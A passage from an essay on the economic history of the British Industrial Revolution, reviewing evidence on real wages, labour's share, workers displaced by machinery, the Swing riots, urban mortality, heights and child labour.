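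The choice of price index cannot fully explain the disagreement about labour's share, because Allen also calculated the share without adjusting for inflation and still found a fall from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. Since he and Crafts both rely on Feinstein's money wages, they must also differ over the size of national income in money terms. On this point other evidence favours Crafts, who compares his results with several independent estimates. One, by Allen himself in 2019, uses tables from the period that list social classes and their incomes, and gives a labour share of 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. Another study puts it at 57.8% in 1856, far above the 44.4% for 1860 in Allen's 2009 data. A large and lasting fall in labour's share now looks unlikely.

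Crafts argues that wages grew slowly because there was little growth to share. He estimates that total factor productivity grew by 0.32% a year from 1770 to 1800, 0.38% from 1800 to 1830 and 0.64% from 1830 to 1860. In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson also find a modest acceleration in productivity growth, from 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800 to 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. Both increases are smaller than the three- to fivefold rise that Brynjolfsson and colleagues require of transformative AI.

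The famous inventions affected only a small part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13% of workers. Steam power added about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870, almost a century after James Watt patented his engine.

### The rival wage series

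All of these comparisons use the money wages that Charles Feinstein published in 1998. Other historians have found larger gains. Gregory Clark built a series from day wages, with a new index of workers' living costs. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, in *Unreal wages?* (2018), used the pay of people hired by the year. Crafts lists the results for 1780 to 1840:

| Series | What it follows | Rise in real wages |
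|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | Earnings of manual workers | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages, Allen's prices | The same earnings | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | Pay of workers on annual contracts | 35% |
| Clark | Day wages | 46.5% |

Output per worker rose by about 38% in the same sixty years. Workers' earnings grew far less than that on Feinstein's figures, almost as much on Humphries and Weisdorf's, and more on Clark's. Nobody has found rapid growth in earnings, and even Clark's figure works out at only 0.6% a year.

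Feinstein and Clark differ mainly over prices. Allen thinks some parts of Clark's price index are better than Feinstein's and others worse, and he reports that an index combining the best of both is much closer to Feinstein's. He adds that Clark's real wages also pause during the Industrial Revolution, though less sharply, and that his own model works almost as well when refitted to Clark's wages.

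Clark's second argument concerns output. He calculates that output per person grew by only 29% between 1760 and 1860, whereas Crafts had earlier estimated 73%. If output grew that slowly and wages that fast, workers were the main winners of industrialization. Clark's low figure depends on a high estimate of national income in 1801, which he based on the rents of newly let property. Allen objects that wartime inflation raised rents on new lettings before those on existing leases, so new rents overstate what the average tenant was paying. Contemporaries put national income at between £204 million and £243 million, in line with the £232 million that most historians had accepted. Clark's growth figure would also mean that productivity rose only in textiles, but studies have found gains in iron, canals, shipping and farming too.

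Historians can convert a day wage into a yearly income only if they know how many days people worked, and they mostly have to guess. Humphries and Weisdorf avoid this guess by using wages from yearly contracts. They conclude that estimates based on day wages overstate workers' incomes in the Middle Ages and understate them during the Industrial Revolution, by which time people were working more days a year.

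Some of the extra income was therefore payment for extra work. Gallardo Albarrán estimates that the working year lengthened from 2,500 hours to 3,200. If all of that increase had come between 1780 and 1840, a 35% rise in annual pay would be a rise of about 5% in hourly pay. People hired by the year may also have differed from casual labourers.

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either newer series to Feinstein's. His finding about labour's share does not depend on the choice, since both newer series would make the share higher. Humphries and Weisdorf themselves calculate a share of about 70% by the middle of the century.

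The newest wage series comes from Paker, Stephenson and Wallis (2025), in *Predictive Modeling the Past*, which they revised in 2026. They returned to Clark's raw data, 39,223 records of day wages in the building trades between 1200 and 1914. The records include an average of only thirteen labourers' wages a year for the whole of England, which is hard to tell from the smooth published series. Clark had filled the gaps by fitting a single regression to seven centuries of data. Paker and colleagues instead trained a machine-learning program on later wages and used it to predict each earlier year's wages, one year at a time. This cut the statistical uncertainty for labourers' wages by about 60%.

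Their main result for 1770 to 1850 is that northern wages, which had been far below London's for more than a century, began to catch up in the 1770s. Industrialization did not fully reverse the old regional pattern until after 1800. Their national average also weights each region by its population. This matters most between about 1650 and 1750, when too many of the surviving records come from London, and much less during Engels' pause.

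The new series cannot be used to settle the disagreement between Feinstein and Clark, which is mainly about prices, because Paker and colleagues adjust for inflation with an existing Bank of England price index. Their figures also measure what institutions paid for building labour, and contractors kept part of that money. Clark deducts 9.5% for this, but Stephenson's earlier research suggests 20% to 30% up to 1800. If the contractors' share changed over time, workers' pay grew at a different rate from the recorded wage. Paker and colleagues also do not estimate how many days people worked, so their series does not measure yearly incomes.

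A reasonable estimate is that real yearly pay rose by 12% to 35% over sixty years. Clark's larger estimate depends on a price index that most other historians have not adopted.

### Why pay grew so slowly

Historians have blamed several things besides the shortage of capital, and each should have left a different pattern:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Scarce capital | The profit rate rises first; wages follow once investment catches up |
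| Population growth | Wages lag while the population grows unusually fast |
| War and bad harvests | Wages dip during the Napoleonic Wars and recover soon after 1815 |
| The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports | Wages stay low until repeal in 1846, then jump |
| Weak bargaining power | Profits grow at labour's expense until workers can organize |

The strongest evidence concerns population growth. In *The Race Between Population and Technology*, Crafts and Mills (2020) estimated how English wages, births and deaths affected one another between 1570 and 1850. In their model, a larger population lowers real wages unless demand for labour also grows. They calculate that the population could grow by 0.4% a year without reducing wages before 1760, and by 1.5% afterwards, as technology improved. Population growth reached 1.5% at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, which left almost no room for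 wages to rise.

They argue that much of this population growth had causes other than wages. People married younger, and fewer died of typhus and smallpox. Without these changes, real wages in their model would have grown by 1.15% a year between 1780 and 1840, instead of the actual 0.15%. Over those sixty years, wages would have doubled instead of rising by 9%.

According to the same model, real wages in 1840 would have been 12% of their 1780 level without industrialization, assuming the limit had stayed at 0.4% and the population had grown as it did. Crafts and Mills do not take that number literally, since people would have postponed marriage or died long before wages fell so far. Hans-Joachim Voth, another economic historian, has guessed that income per person would have fallen by 8% to 18%. On either estimate, the average worker was probably better off than they would have been without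 industrialization, even in the decades when pay stood still. Crafts and Mills repeat the main estimates in *Considering the Counterfactual* (2022), and Crafts suggests in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021) that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome in the circumstances.

The model has two limitations. It ignores any effect of population on invention, though a larger market might encourage new machines and cheaper labour might discourage them. It also treats much of the fall in the age of marriage as independent of industrialization. If industrial jobs made it easier for young people to marry, industrialization caused part of the population surge, and the resulting losses should be counted alongside its gains.

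Population growth cannot explain the pause by itself either. Allen points out that Britain's population grew as fast after 1860 as in the first half of the century, yet wages rose. Although their conclusions differ, his model and that of Crafts and Mills both imply that technical progress with a stable population would have raised wages promptly. Allen stresses the cost of equipping so many new workers, while Crafts and Mills stress the number of workers.

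Harvests failed repeatedly during the Napoleonic Wars, and food prices rose sharply. This can explain low real wages until the wars ended in 1815, but not for long afterwards. In Crafts's table, the consumption wage rises by only 2.4% between 1820 and 1830.

Prices account for the gap between the product wage and the consumption wage. Between 1800 and 1830, the things workers bought became about 14% more expensive relative to the things the country produced. If the two sets of prices had moved together, workers' living standards would have risen by 19% in those decades instead of 5%. The divergence had two causes, expensive food and cheap cotton. Foreign customers received part of the benefit of cheap cotton. A given quantity of British exports bought 44% fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801.

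The Corn Laws kept grain expensive in peacetime too, so they are a better explanation for the 1820s than the war is. Real consumption wages rose by 17% in the 1840s, the decade of repeal, but they had already risen by 11% in the 1830s, while the laws were in force. Large amounts of cheap American grain arrived only after 1870, when wages had been growing for decades. Allen's model tracks wages after 1870 fairly well without this grain, and he concludes that food policy was secondary. That conclusion seems too strong for the years before 1830, given how far the two price levels diverged.

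The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued in 2024 that higher productivity is unlikely to raise wages when workers lack the power to claim a share of the gains. British workers had little power because Parliament outlawed their unions from 1799 to 1824 and few of them could vote. If this held wages down, labour's share of income should have fallen, but the better estimates do not show a fall for the country as a whole. Weak bargaining power may better explain wages in particular trades, such as handloom weaving, where pay collapsed while the national average rose slowly.

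For a later period in Germany, Bartels, Kersting and Wolf find that capital accumulation raised both capital's share of income and inequality, and that trade unions and strikes limited the inequality. This is a reason to expect bargaining to affect how income is divided, but it does not show that weak unions caused the stagnation of British wages.

Slow productivity growth and rapid population growth explain most of the pause in wage growth, and relative prices explain why living standards lagged behind even the wages employers paid. Allen's proposed shortage of capital is a plausible additional cause, and would be the leading explanation if labour's share of income had fallen as far as he first calculated.

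### Was the pattern general?

English wages grew most where industry was concentrated, which suggests that industry itself did not hold them down. Crafts and Mills note that the slow national average combines stagnation in the south with significant growth in the industrial north. The wages of London builders, which are often used to represent everyone's, rose little.

Becker and Hornung (2025), in *Industrialization and the Return to Labor*, tested the connection in Prussia, the largest German state, where industry began to grow rapidly around 1850. They collected the daily wages of unskilled seasonal workers in 667 state forests between 1800 and 1879. These wages are a reasonable guide to unskilled pay more broadly, because the labourers moved freely between forests, farms, mines and factories. Forest wages in the late 1870s also closely match those of ordinary day labourers in 1883, when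 wider records begin. Becker and Hornung measured exposure to industry by distance to coal-bearing rock rather than to mines or factories, whose locations might have depended on local wages.

Real wages in the Prussian forests were largely flat until the 1860s and then rose modestly. Other research on Germany also finds that wages stagnated or fell slightly until the middle of the century. This resembles Engels' pause, as Becker and Hornung note. But unlike Engels' pause, most of the Prussian stagnation came before industrialization, so industry cannot have caused it.

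The regional comparison supports this. Up to the 1840s, wages near coal were no higher than elsewhere. Between 1850 and 1879, wages within 30 kilometres of coal rose by about 11% relative to those farther away, and the gap was still widening in 1914. Household accounts from more than 3,000 families show that low-skilled workers gained most from being near coal, and skilled workers less. The main reasons appear to be steam engines and a growing demand for unskilled labour. A 2022 study cited by Becker and Hornung found that steam engines also raised employment, men's wages and labour's share in France.

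Workers near the coalfields had little bargaining power when they got these rises. The authorities banned most workers' associations until 1869, and the first collective wage agreements in Germany date from 1899.

The method compares regions with each other, so it would miss any effect that raised or lowered wages everywhere in Prussia at once. The local price index relies on wood prices, which followed other prices closely but not perfectly. The wages are those of forest labourers, whose jobs were not the ones machines replaced. A weaver who lost his trade near a coalfield could have ended up much poorer while the unskilled wage around him rose.

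Prussia may have escaped a long pause in wage growth because it industrialized late, when steam engines were already productive. For decades, British employers had early engines that burned too much coal to be worth using in most trades. Prussia had only 1,445 engines in 1849 but 35,431 by 1878, by which time they were far more efficient.

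## Workers whose trades were mechanized

National wage figures don't measure how a machine affects the people in a particular trade. To measure that, historians need to separate incumbents, who already work in the trade, from entrants, who would have joined it later. A count of lost jobs doesn't distinguish a man who loses his trade at 45 from a boy who never gets the chance to learn it, but the boy has more time to find other work. Historians have enough evidence to compare the two groups in four trades: hand spinning, handloom weaving and bootmaking in Britain, and telephone operation in the United States.

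### Hand spinners

Until the 1770s, women and children all over Britain spun wool, cotton and flax into yarn at home. Merchants usually supplied the fibre and paid by the amount spun, and spinners worked most in winter, when farms needed little labour. Spinning was probably the largest source of employment outside farming. The economic historian Benjamin Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the population, did this work in 1770. His earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), estimates that up to 20% of all women and children did.

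Machines then raised output per worker more than a hundredfold in about seventy years. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century, 2,000 hours on a machine introduced in 1780, and 300 hours on the powered machines of about 1795. Machines later spun wool and flax too, and by the 1830s factories had taken over spinning completely.

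Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider relied on observers' accounts of particular places. The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief published parishes' answers to questions about work for women. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work and 14% reported none. The work was described as seasonal by 19%, some of them also counted in the 34%. Among the places that appear in both sources, only one was short of work for women around 1770, and more than 40% had spinning. By 1834 none of them reported spinning, and half were short of work for women.

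These sources show whether a place had work, but not how many women were without it. Machines were not the only cause of women's lack of work. Humphries and Schneider note in *Stranded spinsters* (2018) that demand for farm labour was falling in grain-growing areas at the same time. But some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning even though the commission had not asked about it.

Many displaced spinners became weavers, but weaving could have absorbed less than a fifth of the 700,000. The number of cotton handloom weavers rose by only 132,000 between 1788 and 1820, even if every additional weaver was a former spinner. Many economists of the time nevertheless believed that the spinners had simply moved into weaving, which was booming because yarn had become cheap, and Acemoglu and Johnson largely accept this account. The mills did not employ the rest. In 1851 less than 1% of the population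 worked in the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

Distance and family ties kept many spinners out of the mills. Women spun by hand almost everywhere, especially in East Anglia, the West Country, Yorkshire and Lancashire. The early mills stood beside rivers in places like the Peak District, and later ones clustered in northern towns. Mills paid about twice as much as hand spinning in the 1790s, but a farm labourer's wife in Suffolk could not take a mill job without moving her household to a place with little work for her husband. Mill owners had so much trouble recruiting families that many took on orphans instead.

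Girls who would have learned to spin also lost out, because no other work replaced spinning in much of the countryside. Humphries and Schneider argue that families came to depend on men's wages before those wages could support them, and that many families turned to poor relief. Schneider thinks the loss of spinning is an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not regain its pre-industrial level until the 1980s, though such a long gap must also have had other causes.

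### Handloom weavers

Weavers turned the cheap yarn into cloth on handlooms, mostly at home. Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that their prosperity helped bring about the power loom, which then devalued their skills. The extra yarn of the 1780s increased the demand for weavers, and their earnings rose in the 1790s. These higher earnings made it profitable to develop a machine to replace weavers, even an inefficient one that would not have paid for itself at the old wages.

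Acemoglu and Johnson collect the figures for cotton. Pay is in shillings and pence (12d to the shilling) and does not allow for inflation:

| | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Handloom weaver's weekly pay | Factory worker's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1800 | 108,000 (1788) | Hardly any | Up to 40s | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | Hardly any | 20s | 10s 1d |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 8s 3d | 10s 4d |
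| 1830 | 240,000 | 100,000 (1833) | 6s 3d | About 10s |

In the best years a weaver reportedly earned 40 shillings for four days' work. By the 1830s weavers were working perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for less than a sixth of that. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly earnings would have bought an average of 281 pounds of basic foods around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820. The committee was responding to weavers who wanted government help and had reason to exaggerate, but observers with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

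Overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall in handloom weavers' pay, which is usually blamed on the power loom. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and the number of weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820. Pay seems to have halved by 1806, when almost nobody wove cotton by machine. It more than halved again by 1820, when factories employed about 11,000 weavers, compared with 240,000 working by hand. Even a few machines can push down the price of all cloth, but in the first decade of the nineteenth century a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. Machines became decisive in the 1820s, when a power loom could work up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom.

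From about 1815 factory work paid better than handloom weaving, yet most weavers did not switch. Some historians stress that weavers valued their independence, since at home they chose their own hours and worked beside their families. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this as part of the reason but emphasize the lack of alternatives. Lancashire had no other booming industry, and the enclosure of common land made it harder to return to farming. The factories preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control.

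Unusually, people kept entering handloom weaving as it declined. The number of weavers grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820, while pay fell by more than half. Children in weaving families wound bobbins when they were small and worked a second loom as adolescents, so many of the newcomers had probably grown up with the work. The figures do not track individuals, so they cannot show how many weavers eventually left the trade, or at what age.

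### Telephone operators

American telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women had this job, and the telephone company AT&T was the country's largest employer. Because as many as 40% of operators left each year, a much larger share of women held the job at some point, perhaps 15% of those born around 1900.

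Dial telephones let callers make their own connections. AT&T began to adopt them around 1919, had converted 60% of its telephones by 1940 and did not finish until 1978. In each smaller city, however, the change usually happened all at once. After two or three years of preparation, engineers disconnected the switchboard and connected the new equipment within minutes.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used this timing to measure changes in women's employment. They collected the dates of the changeovers from AT&T's archives and local newspapers, and compared 261 cities that switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that did not, before and after each switch. All the cities had at most 100,000 people. The comparison would be misleading if AT&T had chosen cities where women's work was already growing or shrinking, but employment had followed similar trends in both groups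 before the switches. AT&T switched mainly because calls were getting harder to connect by hand in large networks, not because of local wages.

After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%, a loss of nearly 2% of all the jobs young women held. Yet later cohorts of young women were about as likely to be working as before, and no more likely to be married or still at school. Among young working women, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. Teenagers more often went into restaurant work, which paid less than operator work, and women in their early twenties into office work, which paid about the same. Newspaper advertisements for typists and waitresses increased by roughly 20%, which suggests that employers were seeking these workers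 and not just accepting those who applied.

The result for young women's employment is less certain than the result for operators. The best estimate is no change, but the data only weakly rule out a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs, at just above the 10% significance level. Young women's employment appears to have fallen after the switch in cities dominated by manufacturing, which hired mostly men, and in those that the Great Depression hit hardest.

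To find out what happened to the incumbent operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to identify the same women in censuses ten years apart. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so the usual methods of matching names fail. Feigenbaum and Gross instead traced about 27,000 operators through family trees that genealogists had assembled on the website FamilySearch. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

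Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. Among operators who still had jobs, the typical pay of the occupations they held had fallen by 5% for those whose city had switched and risen by 8% for the others. This measure uses the median earnings of all women in each occupation, so it would miss a pay cut for a woman who stayed in the same occupation.

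Feigenbaum and Gross also describe a government survey from the period that followed 78 women who had lost their jobs. A year later 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked in other industries, though many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

### Bootmakers

English bootmaking changed gradually over sixty years. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, the trade employed about 220,000 people in 1851, roughly one worker in thirty. In the late 1850s, manufacturers adopted sewing machines that could stitch heavy leather, and a worker using the new technology could eventually produce more than four times as much. In at least one district, thousands of bootmakers went on strike for over a year to stop the machines. But demand for boots grew with output, and the trade still employed about 213,000 people in 1911.

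Bootmaking changed almost completely. The economic historian Hillary Vipond used 170 million census records to sort bootmakers by the tasks they did. According to her abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs emerged. The craft shrank because young men stopped entering it, while existing bootmakers seldom lost their work.

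Most of the new jobs therefore went to different people, often in different places. Craft bootmakers had lived all over England, but Northamptonshire and Leicestershire gained nearly half of the new jobs. An ageing bootmaker in Devon could stay there and go on making boots by hand until he retired. His son would have had to either move for a factory job or choose another trade.

Women who stitched the upper parts of boots by hand, known as binders, may have been an exception. *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond, 2020) reports early results showing that nearly every county lost 90% of its binders after the sewing machine arrived. Women also got most of the new machine-stitching jobs, but these were concentrated in the same two counties. Vipond's estimate at that stage was that about 30,000 women had become unemployed. Her later conclusion about bootmakers in general is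 more reassuring, but a binder with a family in another county would have found it hard to move to where the new jobs were.

### Who could move, and who could not

A trade can shrink without dismissals if it shrinks no faster than its members leave. If people work for forty years and are spread evenly across ages, 2.5% retire each year. Craft jobs in bootmaking fell by about two-thirds over sixty years, or 1.8% a year, so retirements alone could have accounted for the decline if few young people joined. Dial switching cut the number of young telephone operators in a city by more than half at once. Many would soon have left anyway, but that did not help the women who had hoped to make a career of the work.

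When a machine spreads through a trade faster than its workers retire, they have to compete for other work with a skill that has lost much of its value. Learning a new skill is a worse investment for them than for people just starting out. After two years of retraining, a 20-year-old might use the new skill for forty years and a 55-year-old for eight. Older workers are also more likely to have a home and a family that tie them to one place. School-leavers can avoid most of these problems by choosing a different job at the start.

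Modern evidence on age is mixed. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a study of industrial robots that found losses concentrated among older displaced workers, but they note that other research on declining occupations finds larger losses among younger or less skilled workers. Age itself may matter less than how much a worker has invested in a trade and what other work is available nearby.

For people entering the workforce, the availability of other work matters most. American offices and restaurants were hiring the kind of young women the telephone company had stopped hiring, so most of them found jobs. Rural England had no comparable work for the daughters of hand spinners. Entrants can also lose by joining a trade already in decline, as the weavers' children did. They had few alternatives and little way of knowing that pay would not recover.

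A slow transition protects existing workers partly at the expense of people who would otherwise have entered the trade, because the trade shrinks by turning them away. The loss was probably modest for young men in Victorian England, who could enter factories or other growing trades. It would be much larger if machines were taking over the alternatives too.

### The Swing riots

Workers who could neither keep their trade nor leave it sometimes turned to protest or violence. Opponents of spinning machines destroyed some of them in the 1770s. Anger among handloom weavers helped draw perhaps 60,000 people to a demonstration for political reform in Manchester in 1819. According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, cavalry charged the crowd and killed up to 18 people. The largest wave of unrest was in the countryside, where labourers carried out more than 3,000 attacks from 1830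 to 1832, many in the name of a mythical leader, Captain Swing.

One of the rioters' main targets was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and farmers could employ women and boys to run it. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to identify parishes with the machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of those parishes, compared with 13.6% of the others. Winter unemployment was also about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread, while summer unemployment was no different.

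This does not prove that the machines caused the riots. The harvest of 1830 was poor, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had reached England. Farmers who feared trouble might also have avoided buying machines, which would make the connection look weaker than it was. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer Swing riots, but before 1830 they had been no more peaceful than other parishes.

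The soil comparison is strong evidence that machines caused unrest, but its estimate of the effect is hard to believe. It implies that each additional machine led to more than six riots, whereas the simple comparison gives about 0.4. One likely reason for the high estimate is that most machines are missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertisements that mentioned one. If the records included only one machine in nine everywhere, the effect of each actual machine would be about 0.7 riots.

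Threshing machines led to fewer riots where labourers could find other work. The association between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the more distant half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families had kept a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons are only suggestive because they do not use the soil method, but they fit the experience of the spinners and weavers, who suffered most where they had no other source of income.

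The government used the army to end the riots, and a special commission sentenced 252 people to death. But the unrest also frightened the landowners who dominated Parliament. Caprettini and Voth cite research that links the unrest to the Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote, though to few of the labourers who had broken the machines.

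## Height, disease and child labour in industrial Britain

People who moved from the countryside to the industrial towns usually earned more, but they and their children were more likely to die young. Manchester grew from about 75,000 people in 1801 to 235,000 in 1841, and life expectancy there around 1840 was below 30 years. In rural Surrey it was 45, according to the University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?*. Wage series record the higher pay in Manchester but don't measure this difference in life expectancy.

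### How moving to towns held down the average

The demographer Robert Woods estimated life expectancy at birth, in years, for places of different sizes. Crafts, in *How Does Technological Progress Impact Work?*, lists the results:

| | 1811–20 | 1861–70 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 36.0 | 37.7 | +1.7 |
| Large towns | 32.5 | 33.0 | +0.5 |
| Small towns | 35.3 | 38.0 | +2.7 |
| Countryside | 43.3 | 46.5 | +3.2 |
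| England and Wales | 41.1 | 41.2 | +0.1 |

Every kind of place became healthier, yet the national figure hardly moved, because a growing share of the population lived in the less healthy places. An invented country with only towns and countryside shows how this works:

| | Countryside | Towns | Share of children born in towns | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 43 | 33 | 20% | 41.0 |
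| Towns grow, nothing else changes | 43 | 33 | 45% | 38.5 |
| Both places also become healthier | 46 | 35 | 45% | 41.1 |

The first average is 0.8 × 43 + 0.2 × 33. In the second row, neither place has become less healthy, but average life expectancy has fallen by two and a half years. The loss falls on the extra children born in towns, who can expect to live ten years less than they would have in the countryside. In the third row, better health in both places makes up for the move to towns.

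The real gap in death rates between town and country may overstate the harm of moving to a town, because poor people die younger wherever they live. Woods thought the poverty of Irish immigrants explained the especially high death rates in some northern towns.

### Did the towns become deadlier?

Szreter and Mooney (1998), in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate*, argued that health also deteriorated within the towns. They estimated that life expectancy in towns of more than 100,000 people was only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, and recovered from the late 1850s. Szreter blamed local politics, particularly ratepayers who would not pay for the services that fast-growing towns needed.

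Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, shows that there is little evidence for such a low point. The estimate for the 1830s comes from Glasgow alone, and the one for the 1840s from Liverpool and Manchester. The Liverpool figure uses deaths in a single year, and the Manchester figure leaves out healthier outskirts that the later figures include. Using seven years of deaths and consistent boundaries, Davenport gets a life expectancy of 27 years for Liverpool and 28 for Manchester, instead of 25.7 and 25.3. The average for seven large towns was 33 years in both 1838–44 and the 1860s.

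Large English towns have no comparable records from before 1838, so we can't rule out that they became deadlier between the 1820s and the 1830s. Davenport looked for such a change in eight smaller places, comparing parish registers up to 1837 with official figures for the surrounding districts afterwards. Of every 1,000 children who reached their first birthday, an average of 76 died before their fifth in 1825–37, rising to 96 in 1838–44 and 99 in the 1850s. Some of the increase was in industrial villages, but the number also rose from 48 to 86 in Morchard Bishop, an isolated farming parish in Devon. Young children's death rates also rose in Stockholm, which grew little in the first half of the century.

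A change this widespread probably had a cause other than factories or bad local government. Davenport's main candidate is scarlet fever, a bacterial infection that had rarely killed anyone in the first decades of the century. It became much more dangerous in the 1830s, apparently because the bacteria changed, and then declined after 1870. In the 1850s it caused 13% of deaths among children aged one to four in England and Wales. If that share applied in Davenport's eight districts, scarlet fever accounted for about 13 of the 99 deaths, or a little over half of the increase since 1825–37.

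Industrialization therefore seems to have damaged health mainly by drawing people into towns, which had been even more dangerous before it began. In the 1750s life expectancy was about 20 years in London and 27.5 in other towns. By 1850 infant mortality in Liverpool and Manchester was no higher than it had been in small market towns a century earlier. Inoculation and vaccination against smallpox explain part of this improvement. Davenport argues that without this improvement, such rapid urban growth would have substantially reduced national life expectancy. A family that left a Devon village for Manchester would still have moved to a less healthy place.

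### Shorter soldiers

In industrial Britain, as among the early farmers, adult height reflects the childhood health of those who survived to adulthood. Armies and prisons measured many men, and in 1990 Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory published a long series of British heights based mainly on military recruits. Average height in the series rose from the mid-eighteenth century until the cohorts born around the 1820s, then fell until the mid-nineteenth century. John Komlos, working with similar records, found that heights were already falling in the late eighteenth century. In 2008 Francesco Cinnirella reanalysed Floud and colleagues' data and also found a decline over much of the period from 1740 to 1865.

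These historians disagree partly because short men are missing from the records. The army turned away recruits below a minimum height, which it changed as its need for men changed. To calculate the average height of the population, historians have to estimate how many short men the army refused, and different methods produce different trends.

Komlos describes the general finding as people shrinking in a growing economy. The World Economic Forum's *Did the industrial revolution make people shorter?* (2015) lists food supply problems, more intense work and unhealthy living conditions as the usual explanations. It also points out how pessimistic the finding is. An economy can grow while some groups lose, but a fall in average height suggests that the average person was worse off.

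Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, argue that the fall in height may not have happened. The British and American armies relied largely on volunteers. Healthy children tend to grow into taller and stronger men, who could earn more in civilian work and had less reason to enlist as civilian pay rose. Suppose that half of a country's young men are 175 cm tall and half are 165 cm. At first 10% of each group enlists, so the average recruit is 170 cm tall, the same as the average man. Civilian pay then rises, especially for the taller men, and enlistment falls to 4% of the taller men and 8% of the shorter men. The average recruit is now 168.3 cm tall, while the average man is still 170 cm.

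Correcting for the minimum height does not solve this problem, because it accounts for short men whom the army refused, and the men missing in this example were tall and never applied. If the argument is right, shorter recruits could even be a sign that civilian life was improving.

Bodenhorn and colleagues reviewed more than 150 studies and found that declining heights appear mainly in selected samples, such as volunteers. Conscript armies measured a much broader range of young men. Davenport notes that French and Swedish conscripts grew taller through most of the nineteenth century, even though more young children were dying there in the middle decades. This fits the objection, but neither country industrialized as early as Britain, so their conscripts cannot show what happened to British heights.

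A more direct test compares men born in the same year who enlisted at different dates. Once they have stopped growing, those who enlist at 24 and those who enlist at 29 should be equally tall on average. If they are not, the kind of man who enlists has changed. Bodenhorn and colleagues applied a test of this kind to four of the samples behind the puzzle and found strong evidence of selection. In *Caveat Lector*, Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz also found it among prisoners, freed slaves and college students. The test detects selection but does not measure the height of the whole population, so heights may have fallen anyway.

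Most of the replies concern the United States. Komlos and Brian A'Hearn defended the finding that American heights declined, and the fall in American life expectancy over the same period supports it. Later research linked soldiers to census records to estimate who enlisted and adjust for it. The adjustment changed the trend, but an overall decline remained. That makes it harder to dismiss the British decline as an effect of recruitment, though the two armies drew on different labour markets.

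The case that average height fell in Britain is strongest for people born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century, when more young children were dying of infections. Repeated illness could have stunted those who survived, though most children who recovered from scarlet fever may have suffered no lasting harm. British heights probably did not rise much while output grew, but the records are too selective to establish how far heights fell or when the fall began.

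### Children at work

Jane Humphries (2012), in *Childhood and child labour in the British industrial revolution*, used the autobiographies of working men. She found that child labour surged in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, with more children working and starting younger. It spread through the newly mechanized factories and workshops and also became entrenched in traditional trades.

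The age at which children started work varied by place. The history website Brewminate gives an average of ten and a half in the countryside, where children scared birds, sowed crops and drove horses, and eleven and a half in towns, where boys ran errands or swept chimneys. Children in the industrial districts usually started younger. Jobs for children were often hard to find outside these districts, so a late start did not necessarily mean that a family could do without the child's wages.

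These differences produce another composition effect. As families moved to industrial districts, the overall average starting age would have fallen even if the average within each district had stayed the same. Migration cannot fully explain the fall, because Humphries finds that children's work also increased in trades that had not mechanized.

The memoirs suggest that employers and families both contributed to child labour. Machines and a finer division of labour created tasks that a child could do almost as well as an adult, so employers had a reason to hire children. Families also had more reason to send them to work. Humphries (2010) draws on more than 600 of these autobiographies and stresses how many boys had no father at home or had many brothers and sisters. Child labour can also sustain itself, because when many children work, adults face more competition and may earn less, so more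 families need a child's wage.

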